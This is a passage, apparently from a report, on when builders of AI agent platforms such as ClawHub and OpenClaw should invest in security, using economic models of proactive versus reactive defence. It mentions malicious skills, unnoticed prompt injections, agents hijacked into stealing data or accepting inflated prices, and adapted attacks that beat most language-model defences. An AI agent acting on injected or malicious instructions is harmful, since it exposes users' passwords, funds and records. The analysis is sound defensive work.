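The result depends on both the uncertainty and the lack of a refund. If the company could cancel and get its money back, it would have no reason to delay. By this logic, a marketplace should be more willing to hire reviewers early than to rebuild its permission system based on a guess, because it can give the reviewers other work later.

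Gordon and colleagues then changed the example so that the company joins a group of firms that share details of their breaches. This lets it predict its own monthly savings with 85% accuracy. The best plan is to hire the consultants immediately if the forecast is high and wait otherwise, which raises the average gain to $646,000. Acting early is worthwhile whenever the forecast is more than 72% accurate.

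The option to wait is therefore worth most to the first platform of its kind. ClawHub had warnings, but no known attack on another skills marketplace to learn from. The Paperclip copies reached skills.sh five months after the disclosure of ClawHavoc. In that time, skills.sh could learn how criminals abuse a skills marketplace by studying ClawHub's losses, without waiting for its own.

Many companies do wait. Gordon and colleagues studied four that had suffered major breaches and found that such firms increase their security spending immediately afterwards. The retailer Target, for example, sped up a planned investment of about $100 million in chip-card technology. Firms therefore behave as the theory predicts, but this doesn't show that they are right to wait. A company that has just lost its customers' data is also under pressure to be seen spending money.

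A builder can learn from attacks without responding to every one. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, simulated an organisation that faces about 60 attacks a year, often in bursts. A policy that adjusted spending after each attack produced up to 15% more net benefit than the best constant level of spending. But when the planner knew the average attack rate, the adaptive policy did at most 0.6% better than a spending schedule fixed in advance. When the planner assumed 27 attacks a year instead of 61, that advantage rose to between 7.6% and 11.4% for an organisation that started with no security. Most of the benefit of observing attacks therefore came from learning how common they were. This favours watching attacks closely at first on a new platform, because there is no record from which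 to estimate their rate.

### Guessing the weakest link

The marketplace operator in the first example had to consider only one attack, but real platforms face many, and their builders must also decide which defences to buy. Böhme and Moore (2010) call their model of this problem the iterated weakest link.

In one example, a defender owns an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 possible threats, each with its own defence. In each round, the defender chooses which threats to block, and the attacker then carries out the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The defender knows the price of every defence but can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker. The estimates start at $15,000 for the easiest attack and rise by $1,000 for each one after it.

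Suppose first that these estimates are exact, and that the attacker gains what the defender loses. Any attack that costs up to $25,000 is then worth making. If G is the attacker's gain, c the cost of the cheapest attack and s the step from one attack to the next, the number of threats to block is

k = ⌊(G − c) / s⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Here that gives 10 + 1 = 11. The twelfth attack would cost $26,000, so the attacker gives up.

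Buying only 10 of the 11 defences would waste money, because the attacker would use the remaining threat and do the same damage. The defender should buy all 11, or none if they cost more than the $25,000 they save. The model gives a return of 51.5% on security spending, which implies that the 11 defences cost about $16,500 a round.

Böhme and Moore then made the estimates of attack costs unreliable and compared a defender who can buy defences only once with one who can add more after seeing attacks. In the table, σ is the standard deviation of an attack's true cost around its estimate, in thousands of dollars.

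| Uncertainty (σ) | One chance: defences | Rounds with an attack | Return | Able to react: initial defences | Rounds with an attack | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | None | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | None | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

When there is a little uncertainty, a defender who has only one chance to invest buys a twelfth defence as a safety margin. A defender who can react to attacks buys only nine and learns from the attacks which others are necessary. This second defender suffers more attacks but gets a much better return, because less of the money goes on threats that turn out to be harmless.

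With more uncertainty, the defender who can buy only once buys nothing. At σ = 4, even with 11 defences, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the other 14 threats is cheap enough to use. Spending $16,500 on those 11 defences would therefore prevent only about $5,100 of expected losses. Buying enough defences to make the asset reasonably safe would cost the defender more than the attacks would.

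The defender who can react still buys seven defences at σ = 4 and three at σ = 8, and makes a positive return in both cases. This is a stronger argument for reacting than the option example, where waiting saved a little money but risked a loss. When uncertainty is high, defences are worth buying only if the defender can react, and being able to react also reduces attacks.

However, the results don't support starting with no defences. Even at the highest uncertainty in the table, the defender begins with three, against the threats that look easiest to exploit. ClawHub opened with no review or scanning, although an attack through its upload page was an obvious threat that a sensible defender would have addressed from the start.

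Later events on ClawHub partly resemble the model, since some attackers changed their methods after ClawHub added scanners. But in the model, a defence bought after an attack works in the next round, whereas near-copies of the first malicious skills were still getting past ClawHub's scanners in May. If a known weakness remains unfixed, the builder keeps suffering losses from attacks that provide no new information.

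Each attack in the model costs the defender only 2.5% of the asset's value, and Böhme and Moore leave out the costs to everyone else. They suggest that government action may be necessary where those costs are large. They also found that a moderately uncertain defender should buy more defences at the outset if these involve sunk costs, which can't be recovered.

### Can a defender who only reacts keep up?

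*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) considers a defender who spends nothing on any route into a system until somebody has attacked through it. The paper proves that, over many attacks, this defender can do almost as well as one who knew the whole system from the start and chose the best fixed defence.

The model represents a computer system as a network of points and routes. A point might be a web server or the database behind it, and the attacker earns a reward for each point they reach. The defender has a fixed budget to divide among the routes. Spending on a route makes it more expensive for the attacker to use but never closes it. In each round, the defender divides the budget, the attacker sees the division and picks a path, and the defender then learns which path the attacker took.

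The defender gives every attacked route a weight and multiplies it by a factor each time an attacker uses the route again. The defender then divides the budget among the routes in proportion to their weights. Suppose attackers have used three equally defensible routes five times, twice and once. With the factor that Barth and colleagues recommend at this stage, about 1.49, the routes get 67%, 20% and 13% of the budget. The factor gets closer to 1 as attacks accumulate, so a single new attack moves less money.

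This is the learning condition in the theorem, which requires the defender to use the whole record of attacks and not just the latest one. A defender who always moved the entire budget to the last route attacked would be easy to exploit, because the attacker could see the change and switch to another route without losing anything.

Barth and colleagues measure success by how little profit the attacker makes. Let B be the budget, E the number of routes and T the number of attacks. If all routes are equally hard to defend (with a difficulty of 1 in the model's units), the attacker's average extra profit per attack, compared with facing the best fixed defence, is at most

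B√(ln E / 2T) + B(ln E + 1) / T.

Both terms shrink as the number of attacks grows. For a system with 20 routes, the limits are:

| Attacks so far | Largest possible extra profit per attack, as a share of the budget |
|---|---|
| 10 | 79% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 4.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.3% |

The guarantee is impressive because it holds even against an attacker who knows the defender's strategy. Adding routes also weakens it surprisingly little, since the bound depends only on the logarithm of their number. But after ten attacks, the guarantee is nearly worthless. In this example, no defence can add more than the whole budget to the cost of one attack, and the reactive defender could be falling short by as much as 79% of that budget. The actual gap could be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is.

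Criminals uploaded 386 malicious skills to ClawHub on 31 January alone. For the purpose of learning, these were closer to one attack than to 386, because most used the same trick and the operators changed nothing between uploads. The theorem is therefore less useful here than the number of uploads may make it seem.

A reactive defender can do better than a proactive one who misjudges what attackers want. Barth and colleagues describe a system with many equally defensible routes, only one of which leads to anything valuable. A proactive defender who doesn't know which one has to spread the budget evenly. A builder who divided a budget equally among OWASP's ten risks would likewise have put only a tenth of it into supply chains, which accounted for most of the confirmed attacks, while a builder who responded to attacks as they happened would soon have moved more of the budget there.

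The theorem applies only if no single attack is catastrophic and the defender can move the budget without penalty. An agent company can easily reassign security staff from one product to another, but it can't as easily move money it has already spent on designing a permission system, or change a format that thousands of published skills rely on.

A victim can also lose far more than the attacker gains. An attacker who gets an agent to delete a company's database may earn nothing. The theorem covers attackers without a financial motive, but it limits only what they gain, so a defender could meet the standard while users suffered serious harm.

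### The cost of being ready to react

A reactive defender has to see attacks to learn from them. The theorem assumes that the defender sees the attacker's path after every round. On agent platforms, outsiders such as Koi and Zenity have often discovered the attacks, and successful prompt injections may go unnoticed. A builder who plans to wait therefore needs monitoring from the start, or the absence of known attacks will mean very little. Barth and colleagues likewise advise companies to install monitoring tools and release fixes faster.

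In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) calculate how a defender should divide spending between finding flaws early and repairing damage quickly. The defender commits to both before the attacker decides how much effort to put in. When attacks are cheap, the best plan in their example spends nothing extra on finding flaws and makes repairs 2.4 times as fast. The expected time under the attacker's control is then 0.30 units, compared with 0.79 under a plan that can improve only discovery, and the defender's total cost, including losses, is 4.10 instead of 6.57.

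These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real platform. But ClawHub resembles the case where attacks are easy to mount, since anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish. The attacker in the example still succeeds about 73% of the time, compared with 79% under the discovery-only plan, so most of the benefit comes from ending each compromise sooner.

If the attacker's costs are about five times higher, the best plan changes to investing enough in discovery and repair to deter attacks altogether. A simple measure that raises those costs, such as a limit on uploads from new accounts, could therefore make prevention a better choice than fast repair.

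Majumdar and Chavan's defender pays for fast repairs before an attack, even though this spending is called "reactive". OpenClaw hadn't made that investment, and outside researchers struggled to report malicious skills to ClawHub. A staffed address for reports and a tested way to withdraw a skill would have cost much less than reviewing every upload, and would have helped whichever attack came first.

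The model also assumes that harm builds up steadily until someone repairs the system. This fits a hijacked server better than an infostealer, which can copy a user's passwords and wallets all at once. Removing the malicious skill an hour later protects people who haven't installed it yet, but doesn't help those who already have.

### Defences for designs that may not last

The argument for waiting is strongest when a product is new and small. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that decides how much AI to deploy and how much to spend on defending it. In the model, the best spending on AI-specific defence depends on the AI's capability multiplied by the size of the losses from a breach. If that figure is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing on AI-specific defence. If it is above 1, the firm should spend 1 less than the square root of that figure for each unit of AI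 it deploys. A figure of 4 therefore calls for one unit of defence per unit of AI, and a figure of 9 calls for two.

OpenClaw may well have been below such a threshold as a weekend project with a handful of users. But it is hard to notice when a product crosses the threshold, and a builder who is right to spend nothing one month can be badly exposed the next. OpenClaw drew two million visitors in a single week, and the first known malicious skill appeared at about the same time.

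Early products also change quickly, so money spent on protecting them can be wasted. OpenAI's controls on ChatGPT plugins lost their purpose when it shut plugins down in 2024. Three months after MCP's first login rules came out, a revision let servers rely on a separate login service, so a developer who had just built their own to meet the original rules may have had little further use for it.

If a component has a one-in-three chance of being replaced each quarter, a defence that works only for that component has about a 20% chance of still being useful after a year. Callegaro and colleagues model this effect as a steady loss of protection. At the faster of the two rates they compare, only about 37% of the original protection remains after a year without new spending. Both the benefit of investing and the best amount to invest are then lower than if defences lasted indefinitely. Their model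 is general, and nobody knows how quickly agent defences go out of date.

But rapid change also makes lessons from attacks go out of date. A reactive builder who studies how criminals abuse one design may find that the next design has different weaknesses. If the design changes every few months and lessons take just as long to learn, the builder is always defending the previous version. The theorem from Barth and colleagues does not apply here, because it assumes that the routes through a system stay the same while the defender learns.

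Change also affects some defences more than others. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) contrasts detection, which defenders must keep updating as attackers improve, with removing a dangerous power from an agent, which they do once. No attacker, however skilled, can trick an agent into using a bank password it doesn't have. On this view, the faster AI advances, the stronger the case for limiting agents' powers over relying on detection.

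That is a good reason not to postpone every defence just because designs are changing. A scanner tuned to the current format of skills might be obsolete within a year, while a rule that skills can't read saved passwords would make sense under almost any format. But removing a power has continuing drawbacks. Users lose a useful feature for as long as the limit lasts, and developers have to reapply the limit whenever they add a tool that could restore the same power.

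### Flaws that nobody exploits

Most known software flaws are never exploited, as far as anyone can tell. A company that tries to fix all of them will spend much of its effort preventing attacks that would never happen. Barth and colleagues describe a software maker that finds five equally serious flaws in a product. A proactive company would divide its resources equally among them, whereas a reactive company could concentrate on the flaw that attackers use.

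The argument has some force for agent platforms, whose developers receive many security reports. OpenClaw's team published 535 security advisories in less than four months, yet the best-documented thefts from its users involved malicious skills and ordinary infostealers. When developers worked on obscure flaws in the program, they had less time to police the marketplace.

However, the rate of exploitation is low partly because people fix flaws before attackers use them. Attackers have less reason to use a flaw that most users have already patched, so a flaw may look harmless because somebody fixed it in time. A builder who waited for attacks before fixing flaws could not expect the rate to stay low.

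The time to react also varies greatly. It was less than 20 hours for the second Langflow flaw, but about seven months for the one in Flowise. A team that can fix a flaw and get the update to its users within a day can reasonably set priorities by watching what attackers do. A slower team would have had time to fix the Flowise flaw but not the Langflow one.

A builder can use other evidence to set priorities before anyone attacks. A flaw that lets a stranger run code on a server without logging in is an obvious priority, and both Langflow flaws allowed this. Setting priorities this way is closer to Böhme and Moore's strategy of blocking the easiest attacks first than to waiting for proof about each one.

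### Losses too large to learn from

All these arguments assume that the defender survives the first attack and can learn from it. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that a reactive strategy is unsuitable for catastrophic attacks, because the defender has no later round in which to apply the lesson. Majumdar and Chavan similarly note that learning from an incident can help prevent the next one, but that their mathematical guarantee does not cover the harm done by the first.

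Whether a loss is catastrophic depends on who suffers it. ClawHub survived ClawHavoc and tripled in size in the eleven days after 5 February. A user whose cryptocurrency wallet was emptied could not reverse the payment, and a better scanner the following week would not have recovered the money. The operator can therefore meet the conditions for waiting while some of its users do not.

A platform's first serious attack can also be large enough to put it out of business. One malicious instruction could work on thousands of similar agents before anyone responds, and one poisoned package, as with LiteLLM, can reach every project that installs it automatically. No agent platform is known to have collapsed after an attack, but a few months of records from a new kind of product are weak evidence about rare events.

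A builder can decide separately for each of an agent's powers whether to wait for attacks before spending on security. If an agent can only draft emails, its mistakes are usually reversible, and the builder can learn from the first few attacks with modest losses. If it can transfer money, delete backups or publish software that other companies install automatically, the first attack may do permanent damage. The arguments for waiting don't apply to those powers unless the builder first limits how much harm one attack can do, for example by capping payments or keeping backups where the agent can't access them.

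## When does it pay to invest before attacks appear?

Early investment pays when a defence will cost more to add later, when other people bear part of the loss, when attackers can do their damage before the builder responds, or when customers avoid a product they don't trust. Waiting was slightly cheaper in the earlier marketplace example, but any one of these conditions can reverse that result.

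In that example, a defence costs 10 (in thousands of dollars), the chance of attack is 30%, and attacks on an undefended marketplace cost 20 in each of two periods. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Invest now | Wait and see |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0.3 × (20 + 10) = 9 |
| Adding the defence later costs 15 | 10 | 0.3 × (20 + 15) = 10.5 |
| Outsiders also lose 10 in the first period | 10 | 0.3 × (20 + 10 + 10) = 12 for society, but still 9 for the builder |
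| The later defence arrives a quarter of a period late | 10 | 0.3 × (20 + 5 + 10) = 10.5 |
| Early security wins business worth 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 9 |

Small changes are enough because the two strategies differed by only 1 to begin with. The numbers are invented, so the important question is which agent platforms meet these conditions.

### Retrofit cost and lock-in

Retrofit cost is the cost of adding a defence after a system is in wide use. In the example, investing early is the better choice once this cost exceeds 13.3, which is a third more than the original price.

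Software engineers have long found much larger increases. *The Days Before Zero Day* (Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson, 2016) cites a NASA survey in which an error that costs $1 to fix while a team is writing the requirements costs $5 to $7 during design, $50 to $177 in testing, and $100 to $1,000 once the system is in operation. The survey dates from 2004, when correcting software already in use was often harder than it is now, and it covered errors in general rather than security errors specifically.

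Some security measures are much harder than others to add to an existing agent platform. ClawHub started scanning skills eleven days after the first known malicious one, and there is little sign that the delay made scanning harder to add. Permission lists that the platform enforces would be much harder to add late. Of the 6,061 skills whose headers Pandey and colleagues could read, only about 316, or 5%, declared permissions that covered everything they could do. If a platform began to enforce those lists, skill authors would have to correct most of the other skills that use tools.

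Suppose binding lists cost $10,000 to introduce at launch, and adding them later costs another $50 for each skill already published, for an hour of its author's time. With 67 published skills, the retrofit cost passes $13,300 and investing early becomes cheaper. With more than 200, the retrofit costs over $20,000, which is more than the loss it would prevent in the second period. The operator would then leave the weakness in place even after an attack, a situation known as lock-in. If five periods of losses lay ahead instead of one, the limit would rise to 1,800 skills. ClawHub had 2,857 by the start of February. Authors would bear most of the cost in this example, but an operator who broke thousands of skills could expect to lose authors and users.

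Morabito and Tatipamula (2026), in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, warn of lock-in on a larger scale. They argue that once a protocol is in use worldwide, even its flawed parts become nearly impossible to replace. They are writing about agents in robots, vehicles and medical devices, which stay in service for years even though their AI models may change within weeks. Developers can update software agents much more easily, so lock-in there is more likely to come from shared formats that many people's work depends on. Even those formats can change early on. For example, the Model Context Protocol project revised its login rules after three months.

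Retrofit cost also explains why Böhme and Moore advise a moderately uncertain defender to buy more defences at the outset when there are sunk costs. In their model, a sunk cost is a charge for changing the defences of a running system, so a defender pays it each time they add defences after an attack, but not for defences bought at the outset. The security consultants' fee in the earlier example was also a sunk cost, but it was a reason to wait, because the company couldn't recover it and would pay no more by hiring them a month later.

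### Finding weaknesses before attackers do

A builder can learn where a system is weak by examining it before release, and Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson extended the weakest-link model to include this. The argument for waiting depends on the assumption that builders learn about weaknesses only from attacks.

In the extended model, the development team can hold design reviews, which are 60% effective at finding flaws, and run tests, which are 30% effective. This work makes the defender's estimates of attack costs more accurate. It also removes easy attacks, so the attacker's costs rise more steeply from each attack to the next. After r reviews and t tests, the step between one attack's cost and the next, in thousands of dollars, is

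s = √(1 + 0.6r + 0.3t).

Without any reviews or tests, each attack costs $1,000 more than the next easiest one, and a defender who knows the exact costs has to block 11 threats. With 8 reviews and 24 tests, that step rises to about $3,600. The easiest attack still costs $15,000 and the attacker still gains $25,000, so only three attacks are worth making.

| Work before release | Return on security spending | Defences at release |
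|---|---|---|
| None, attack costs very uncertain | 25.1% | 0 |
| None, attack costs known exactly | 33.5% | 11 |
| 1 review, 1 test | 34.5% | 5 |
| 5 reviews, 1 test | 40.6% | 4 |
| 8 reviews, 24 tests | 44.6% | 3 |
| 25 reviews, 25 tests | 42.6% | 3 |

A single review and a single test give a slightly better return than perfect knowledge of the attacks without them. The return then rises to 44.6% before falling, because the last reviews and tests cost more than they save. (The 33.5% is lower than the 51.5% that Böhme and Moore reported for what appear to be the same settings, so it is safest to compare figures only within this table.)

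The saving comes from running fewer defences later. In the model, a review costs as much as running one defence for three rounds, and a test costs as much as running one for a single round. The 8 reviews and 24 tests therefore cost as much as running one defence for 48 rounds. Running 3 defences instead of 11 saves the cost of 8 defences each round, so if those 3 are enough, the early work pays for itself after 6 of the 25 rounds.

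Heitzenrater and colleagues assume that the team correctly fixes every flaw it finds. They also leave out the cost of releasing later, which matters to a builder competing for users. But they count only one installation of the software. Fixing a flaw in OpenClaw before release would have fixed it on every user's machine, so the benefit could be much larger.

Reviewers can't inspect the code of skills that strangers haven't written yet. But a design review of ClawHub would probably have covered who could publish skills, and the operator could have learned before any attack that almost anyone could.

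### Losses that fall on other people

An externality is a loss that falls on people who didn't decide how much to spend on security. When outsiders lose 10 in the example, waiting saves the builder 1 but costs society as a whole 2. The builder would choose to invest early only if it had to bear at least a third of the outsiders' loss.

The example overstates builders' incentive to invest, because it assumes that the operator bears all the direct losses of 20 a period. An operator that bore less than half of them would not buy the defence even after an attack, since it would pay 10 to save less than 10. On ClawHub, the stolen passwords and wallets belonged to users. Attacks can also harm people who never chose the product. The postmark-mcp server copied emails whose recipients had probably never heard of it, and Hugging Face suffered the break-in when OpenAI resumed its tests in July 2026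 after a warning.

The threshold in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* implies that a firm may spend nothing on AI-specific defence when others bear some of the losses from a breach. Suppose a system's capability multiplied by its total breach losses is 4, which justifies one unit of defence per unit of AI. If the firm bears only a quarter of the losses, the product is 1 for the firm, and its best choice is to spend nothing.

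Externalities can lead firms to spend too much on security as well as too little. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) cites two lines of research. Where breaches spread from one firm to another, firms spend less than would be best for society. But if attackers select their targets, a firm's defences may divert them to its neighbours, and firms can end up spending too much. A marketplace that limits uploads might push criminals towards a competitor, whereas one that helps shut down the criminals' servers also protects other marketplaces.

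### A simulation of required spending

Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, tested whether companies do better when each chooses its own security spending or when all must spend a minimum. They simulated 5,000 companies, 50 ransomware gangs and 200 insurers, using published data on company sizes, ransoms and recovery costs. Each round works as follows:

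1. Every company estimates its risk from the share of companies that paid ransoms in the previous round. It then buys security, buys insurance or does nothing, depending on which has the lowest expected cost.
2. Each gang picks 100 companies at random. It attacks those where it expects a profit, if it can afford the attack.
3. The company's security either stops the attack or fails, with a probability that depends on its spending. If it fails, the company pays the ransom and the cost of recovery.

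Two-thirds of security spending lasts for only one round. The remaining third carries over but loses 40% of its value each round.

| Required spending each round | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None | Companies lose everything, mostly to ransoms and recovery costs |
| 1% of wealth | Companies lose everything, mostly to security spending |
| 2% | Attacks stop, and companies keep a sizeable share of their wealth |
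| 3% to 5% | Attacks stop, but companies spend more than they need to |

Without a minimum, companies lost all their wealth in every one of 100 runs. They based their estimates of risk on the previous round's victims, so they were reacting to attacks. The average share of attacks they stopped soon fell from 28% to almost zero. It rose again later, but by then the gangs had taken most of the money.

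The comparison between the 1% and 2% minimums is the simulation's strongest evidence for acting early. Average security eventually rose above 70% with both, but it took about 10 rounds with the 2% minimum and 600 with the 1% minimum. With the 1% minimum, gangs survived by robbing small, weakly defended companies until even the strong companies had spent all their wealth on security. With the 2% minimum, attacks became expensive before the gangs were rich enough to afford them. Companies also spent less on security in total, because the threat ended within about 50 rounds.

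The 70% follows from the model's formulas. Part of each round's spending carries over, so a company that spends 2% every round builds up protection worth 3%, which stops 71% of attacks.

In the voluntary version, each company made the best choice for itself in each round, but attackers used money from the weak companies to attack the rest. Mandatory insurance made the insurers about 10% richer but otherwise hardly changed the outcome.

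The 2% figure is not a target for agent platforms. Hastings and Sethumadhavan acknowledge that real companies don't lose everything to ransomware, and say that the direction of the results matters more than the values. In the main version, companies earn no income. When their wealth instead grew by 1% or more each round, it outpaced the ransoms even though average security dropped to zero. The case for a minimum therefore depends heavily on the assumption of no income, which is false for most businesses.

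The simulation also fits agents poorly because it leaves out breaches that spread from one company to another. Ransomware gangs make money from each victim separately, while a poisoned package can reach thousands of victims at once. Including such breaches would probably strengthen the argument for a minimum. But companies in the model also can't waste the required 2% on the wrong defence, because there is only one kind of security and it always works to some degree.

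### Less time to react

A builder who waits has to respond before the damage adds up. In the marketplace example, a delay of one-sixth of a period in adding the defence removes the advantage of waiting.

Attackers are getting faster. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In 2025, attackers began exploiting a flaw an estimated seven days before its patch came out, on average. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. The median time before this handoff fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, largely because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Meanwhile, the median time before victims discovered an intruder rose from 11 days to 14.

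Repairs are much slower. The credit-rating company Moody's found that the median time to patch a flaw that attackers are known to have exploited was 87 days (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The 7-day figure is a mean and comes from different data, so the two can't be added to get a typical period of exposure, but the gap between them is so large that this matters little when comparing them.

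AI agents could shorten the time further. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that a criminal group used a team of agents to steal credentials on a large scale. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, expects criminals to prefer "attacks that are faster than we can respond to". Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes a developer whose agents found a way to exploit a flaw before the public patch, when he knew only roughly what the flaw was about. Open-source projects often discuss a flaw privately while they prepare a fix, which is much less safe if a rumour is enough to produce an attack.

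Automation also weakens the argument that most flaws are harmless because nobody exploits them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) attributes the low rate of exploitation to attackers not having time to use all the flaws that exist. If agents do the work, attackers can exploit more flaws. New platforms also usually start with little investment by either side. The same paper cites research by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that at that stage, extra investment by both sides tends to help the attacker, and that it helps the defender only at higher levels.

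This evidence has limits. Kutscher writes that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from basic human and systemic failures, and does not consider AI the direct cause of that year's breaches. Nichols and colleagues say that defenders' response times have also fallen from weeks or months to minutes or hours in many situations, but they doubt that this will be enough against autonomous agents.

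Fast attacks make it more worthwhile to invest early in measures that limit damage, such as sandboxes and spending limits. If attackers exploit a flaw a week before the patch exists, even a team that installs patches within an hour is exposed for a week. These measures can reduce the damage during that week, whether or not anyone knows about the flaw.

### Would more people use a safer agent?

Security may also bring in business that an unsafe product would lose. Hayum and colleagues argue that the main barrier to getting economic value from agents is increasingly security rather than capability. They expect few problems when all of an agent's inputs come from trusted colleagues. But many valuable jobs involve strangers' emails, websites or other agents, and an organisation has to consider what a hijacked agent could do. A hospital might worry that an attacker could use its database agent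 to steal patients' records, and a company might worry that its purchasing agent could accept grossly inflated prices.

On this view, early security is partly an investment in sales, and it pays off even if no attack comes. In the marketplace example, extra business worth just over 1 would make early investment the better choice.

The argument is plausible for companies, but Hayum and colleagues offer no measurements of lost sales, and weak security has often not deterred individual users. OpenClaw attracted two million visitors in a week even though its sandbox was optional and it did not check skills. ClawHub tripled in size soon after researchers exposed hundreds of malicious skills there. ChatGPT plugins were safer but attracted few users. OpenClaw's developers tightened permissions once companies began to use it in production, which suggests that business customers care more about security.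 A builder who wants hobbyists first and companies later may therefore see little commercial reason to invest in security early, even though adding it later costs more.

### The risks of early rules

If builders spend too little on security because other people bear the losses, a government could require a minimum. But it might require the wrong defence, because people who write a rule before attacks appear are as uncertain as the builders, and their mistake would affect every builder the rule covers. For example, the designers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) added login rules about six months before the first known criminal MCP server appeared, but the attack got in another way.

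Defences can also look much better in tests than they are. Hayum and colleagues cite a study of 12 defences for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. When researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. A rule requiring one of these defences because of its original test results would have forced builders to pay for very little protection.

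Mandatory standards make this worse because they are hard to replace. Morabito and Tatipamula want security built in from the start, but they also warn against standardising agent technology before people understand its long-term effects. Their example is QUIC, an internet protocol that began at Google and needed years of standardisation and significant redesign before general adoption. A rule that requires a result, such as being able to withdraw a malicious skill within an hour, leaves more room for better methods than one that requires a particular scanner.

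Early rules may also favour large firms, because audits, certificates and reporting staff often have a large fixed cost. A $50,000 security audit takes half the revenue of a marketplace that earns $100,000 a year, but 0.05% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. A project like OpenClaw, which one person began in a weekend, might never have been released under such rules. The simulated minimum avoids this problem because it is a percentage of each company's wealth.

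Identity checks for agents raise a similar problem. Hayum and colleagues recommend them as an accessible first step, with the developer or cloud company vouching for an agent's model and software. They acknowledge that this may not be feasible for an openly available model running on someone's own computer, since the owner can change any part and misreport it. Networks that require proof of identity might shut out such agents. Hayum and colleagues suggest that relying on trusted intermediaries could be an advantage, but it would also give the large companies that act as intermediaries more control over who can take part.

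These objections apply most strongly to detailed technical mandates. They apply less to a builder's own early spending, which the builder can change, or to making the builder pay for more of the harm, which leaves the choice of defence to the people who know the product best. But liability can fail when a project is too small to pay for the damage it causes.

### Cheap general measures and costly specific ones

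The cost of a defence and the number of threats it covers both affect when to buy it. If a defence costs the same now or later, and the builder would buy it after an attack, investing now is cheaper when

c < pL / (1 − p),

where c is the cost of the defence, p the chance of an attack it would stop, and L the loss before the builder can react. With a 30% chance and a loss of 20, the limit is about 8.6.

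The table keeps the loss at 20. For the general measure, it assumes three independent threats, each with a 30% chance of appearing, so the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

| Defence | Cost | Chance that it is needed | Invest now | Wait and see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, against one threat | 2 | 30% | 2 | 6.6 |
| Costly, against one threat | 10 | 30% | 10 | 9 |
| Costly, against one unlikely threat | 10 | 5% | 10 | 1.5 |
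| Costly, against three threats | 10 | 66% | 10 | 19.7 |

Several measures are cheap and protect against many kinds of attack, so they don't depend on predicting the attacker's method correctly. A marketplace can limit uploads from new accounts, have staff monitor an address for security reports, and prepare a way to withdraw skills. Developers can pin the versions of the components they use. ISACA's *AI Has Squeezed the Vulnerability Exploitation Clock* (2026), written for heads of security, similarly recommends systemic fixes over piecemeal patching, and reducing the number of places an attacker can target. No one has yet seen criminals poison an agent's memory or fake messages between agents, so defences specific to those methods can more easily wait, unless a successful attack could make the builder's own agent do irreversible harm.

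General measures can be burdensome too. A sandbox that is on by default makes many jobs harder for honest users. Binding permission lists, another general measure, become harder to introduce with every skill that strangers publish. An operator who wants them has to adopt them while the marketplace is small, when it may not yet have attracted attackers and the operator has the least money to spend.

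## What do earlier technologies show about the timing of security?

The economic models depend on costs and probabilities that nobody has measured for agent platforms, but older technologies have longer records. The most direct evidence on timing comes from American hospitals, where early security spending was associated with slightly fewer breaches. App stores, email and payment cards provide examples both for investing early and for waiting.

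### Hospitals that spent before a breach

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared security spending before a breach with spending after one. In Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, Johnson reported that the study covered 2,386 American hospitals over five years, and that proactive investments were associated with lower failure rates than reactive ones. He was arguing against researchers who advise organisations to observe attacks first and not spend money on "phantom dangers".

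The study used survival analysis to estimate the hazard, which is the rate at which organisations that have not yet failed go on to fail. In a version of the analysis that valued each hospital's security tools in dollars, each extra unit of proactive spending was associated with a 4% lower hazard (a ratio of 0.960). Reactive spending made no measurable difference (0.998). The published table doesn't define a unit, so readers can't convert the 4% into a return on money spent.

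The 4% estimate has a margin of error running from about 1% to 7%. The difference between proactive and reactive spending is less certain. If the two estimates are independent, that difference is about 1.7 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of two. The study's evidence that proactive spending helps is therefore stronger than its evidence that proactive spending helps more than reactive spending.

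Proactive spending had a weaker effect where the law put pressure on hospitals. Combining the coefficients gives a reduction in hazard of about 0.9% per unit of spending, instead of 4%. According to a student's summary, Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, an organisation under a mandate may try to satisfy the rule without analysing its own threats. But spending may have added less because these hospitals were already safer, so its weaker effect is not an argument against such laws. In the same model, the law was associated with a 79% lower hazard for a hospital with no security spending.

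Well-run hospitals may also both invest early and have fewer breaches. A careful manager buys encryption before a breach, but also trains staff, closes old accounts and keeps laptops locked away. Those other precautions would reduce breaches even if the encryption did nothing. The study's definitions add to the problem, because they count spending as reactive only if the hospital has already had a breach. Kwon and Johnson adjusted for size, teaching status and self-selection, but they had no direct measure of good management.

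### Why more security can go with more breaches

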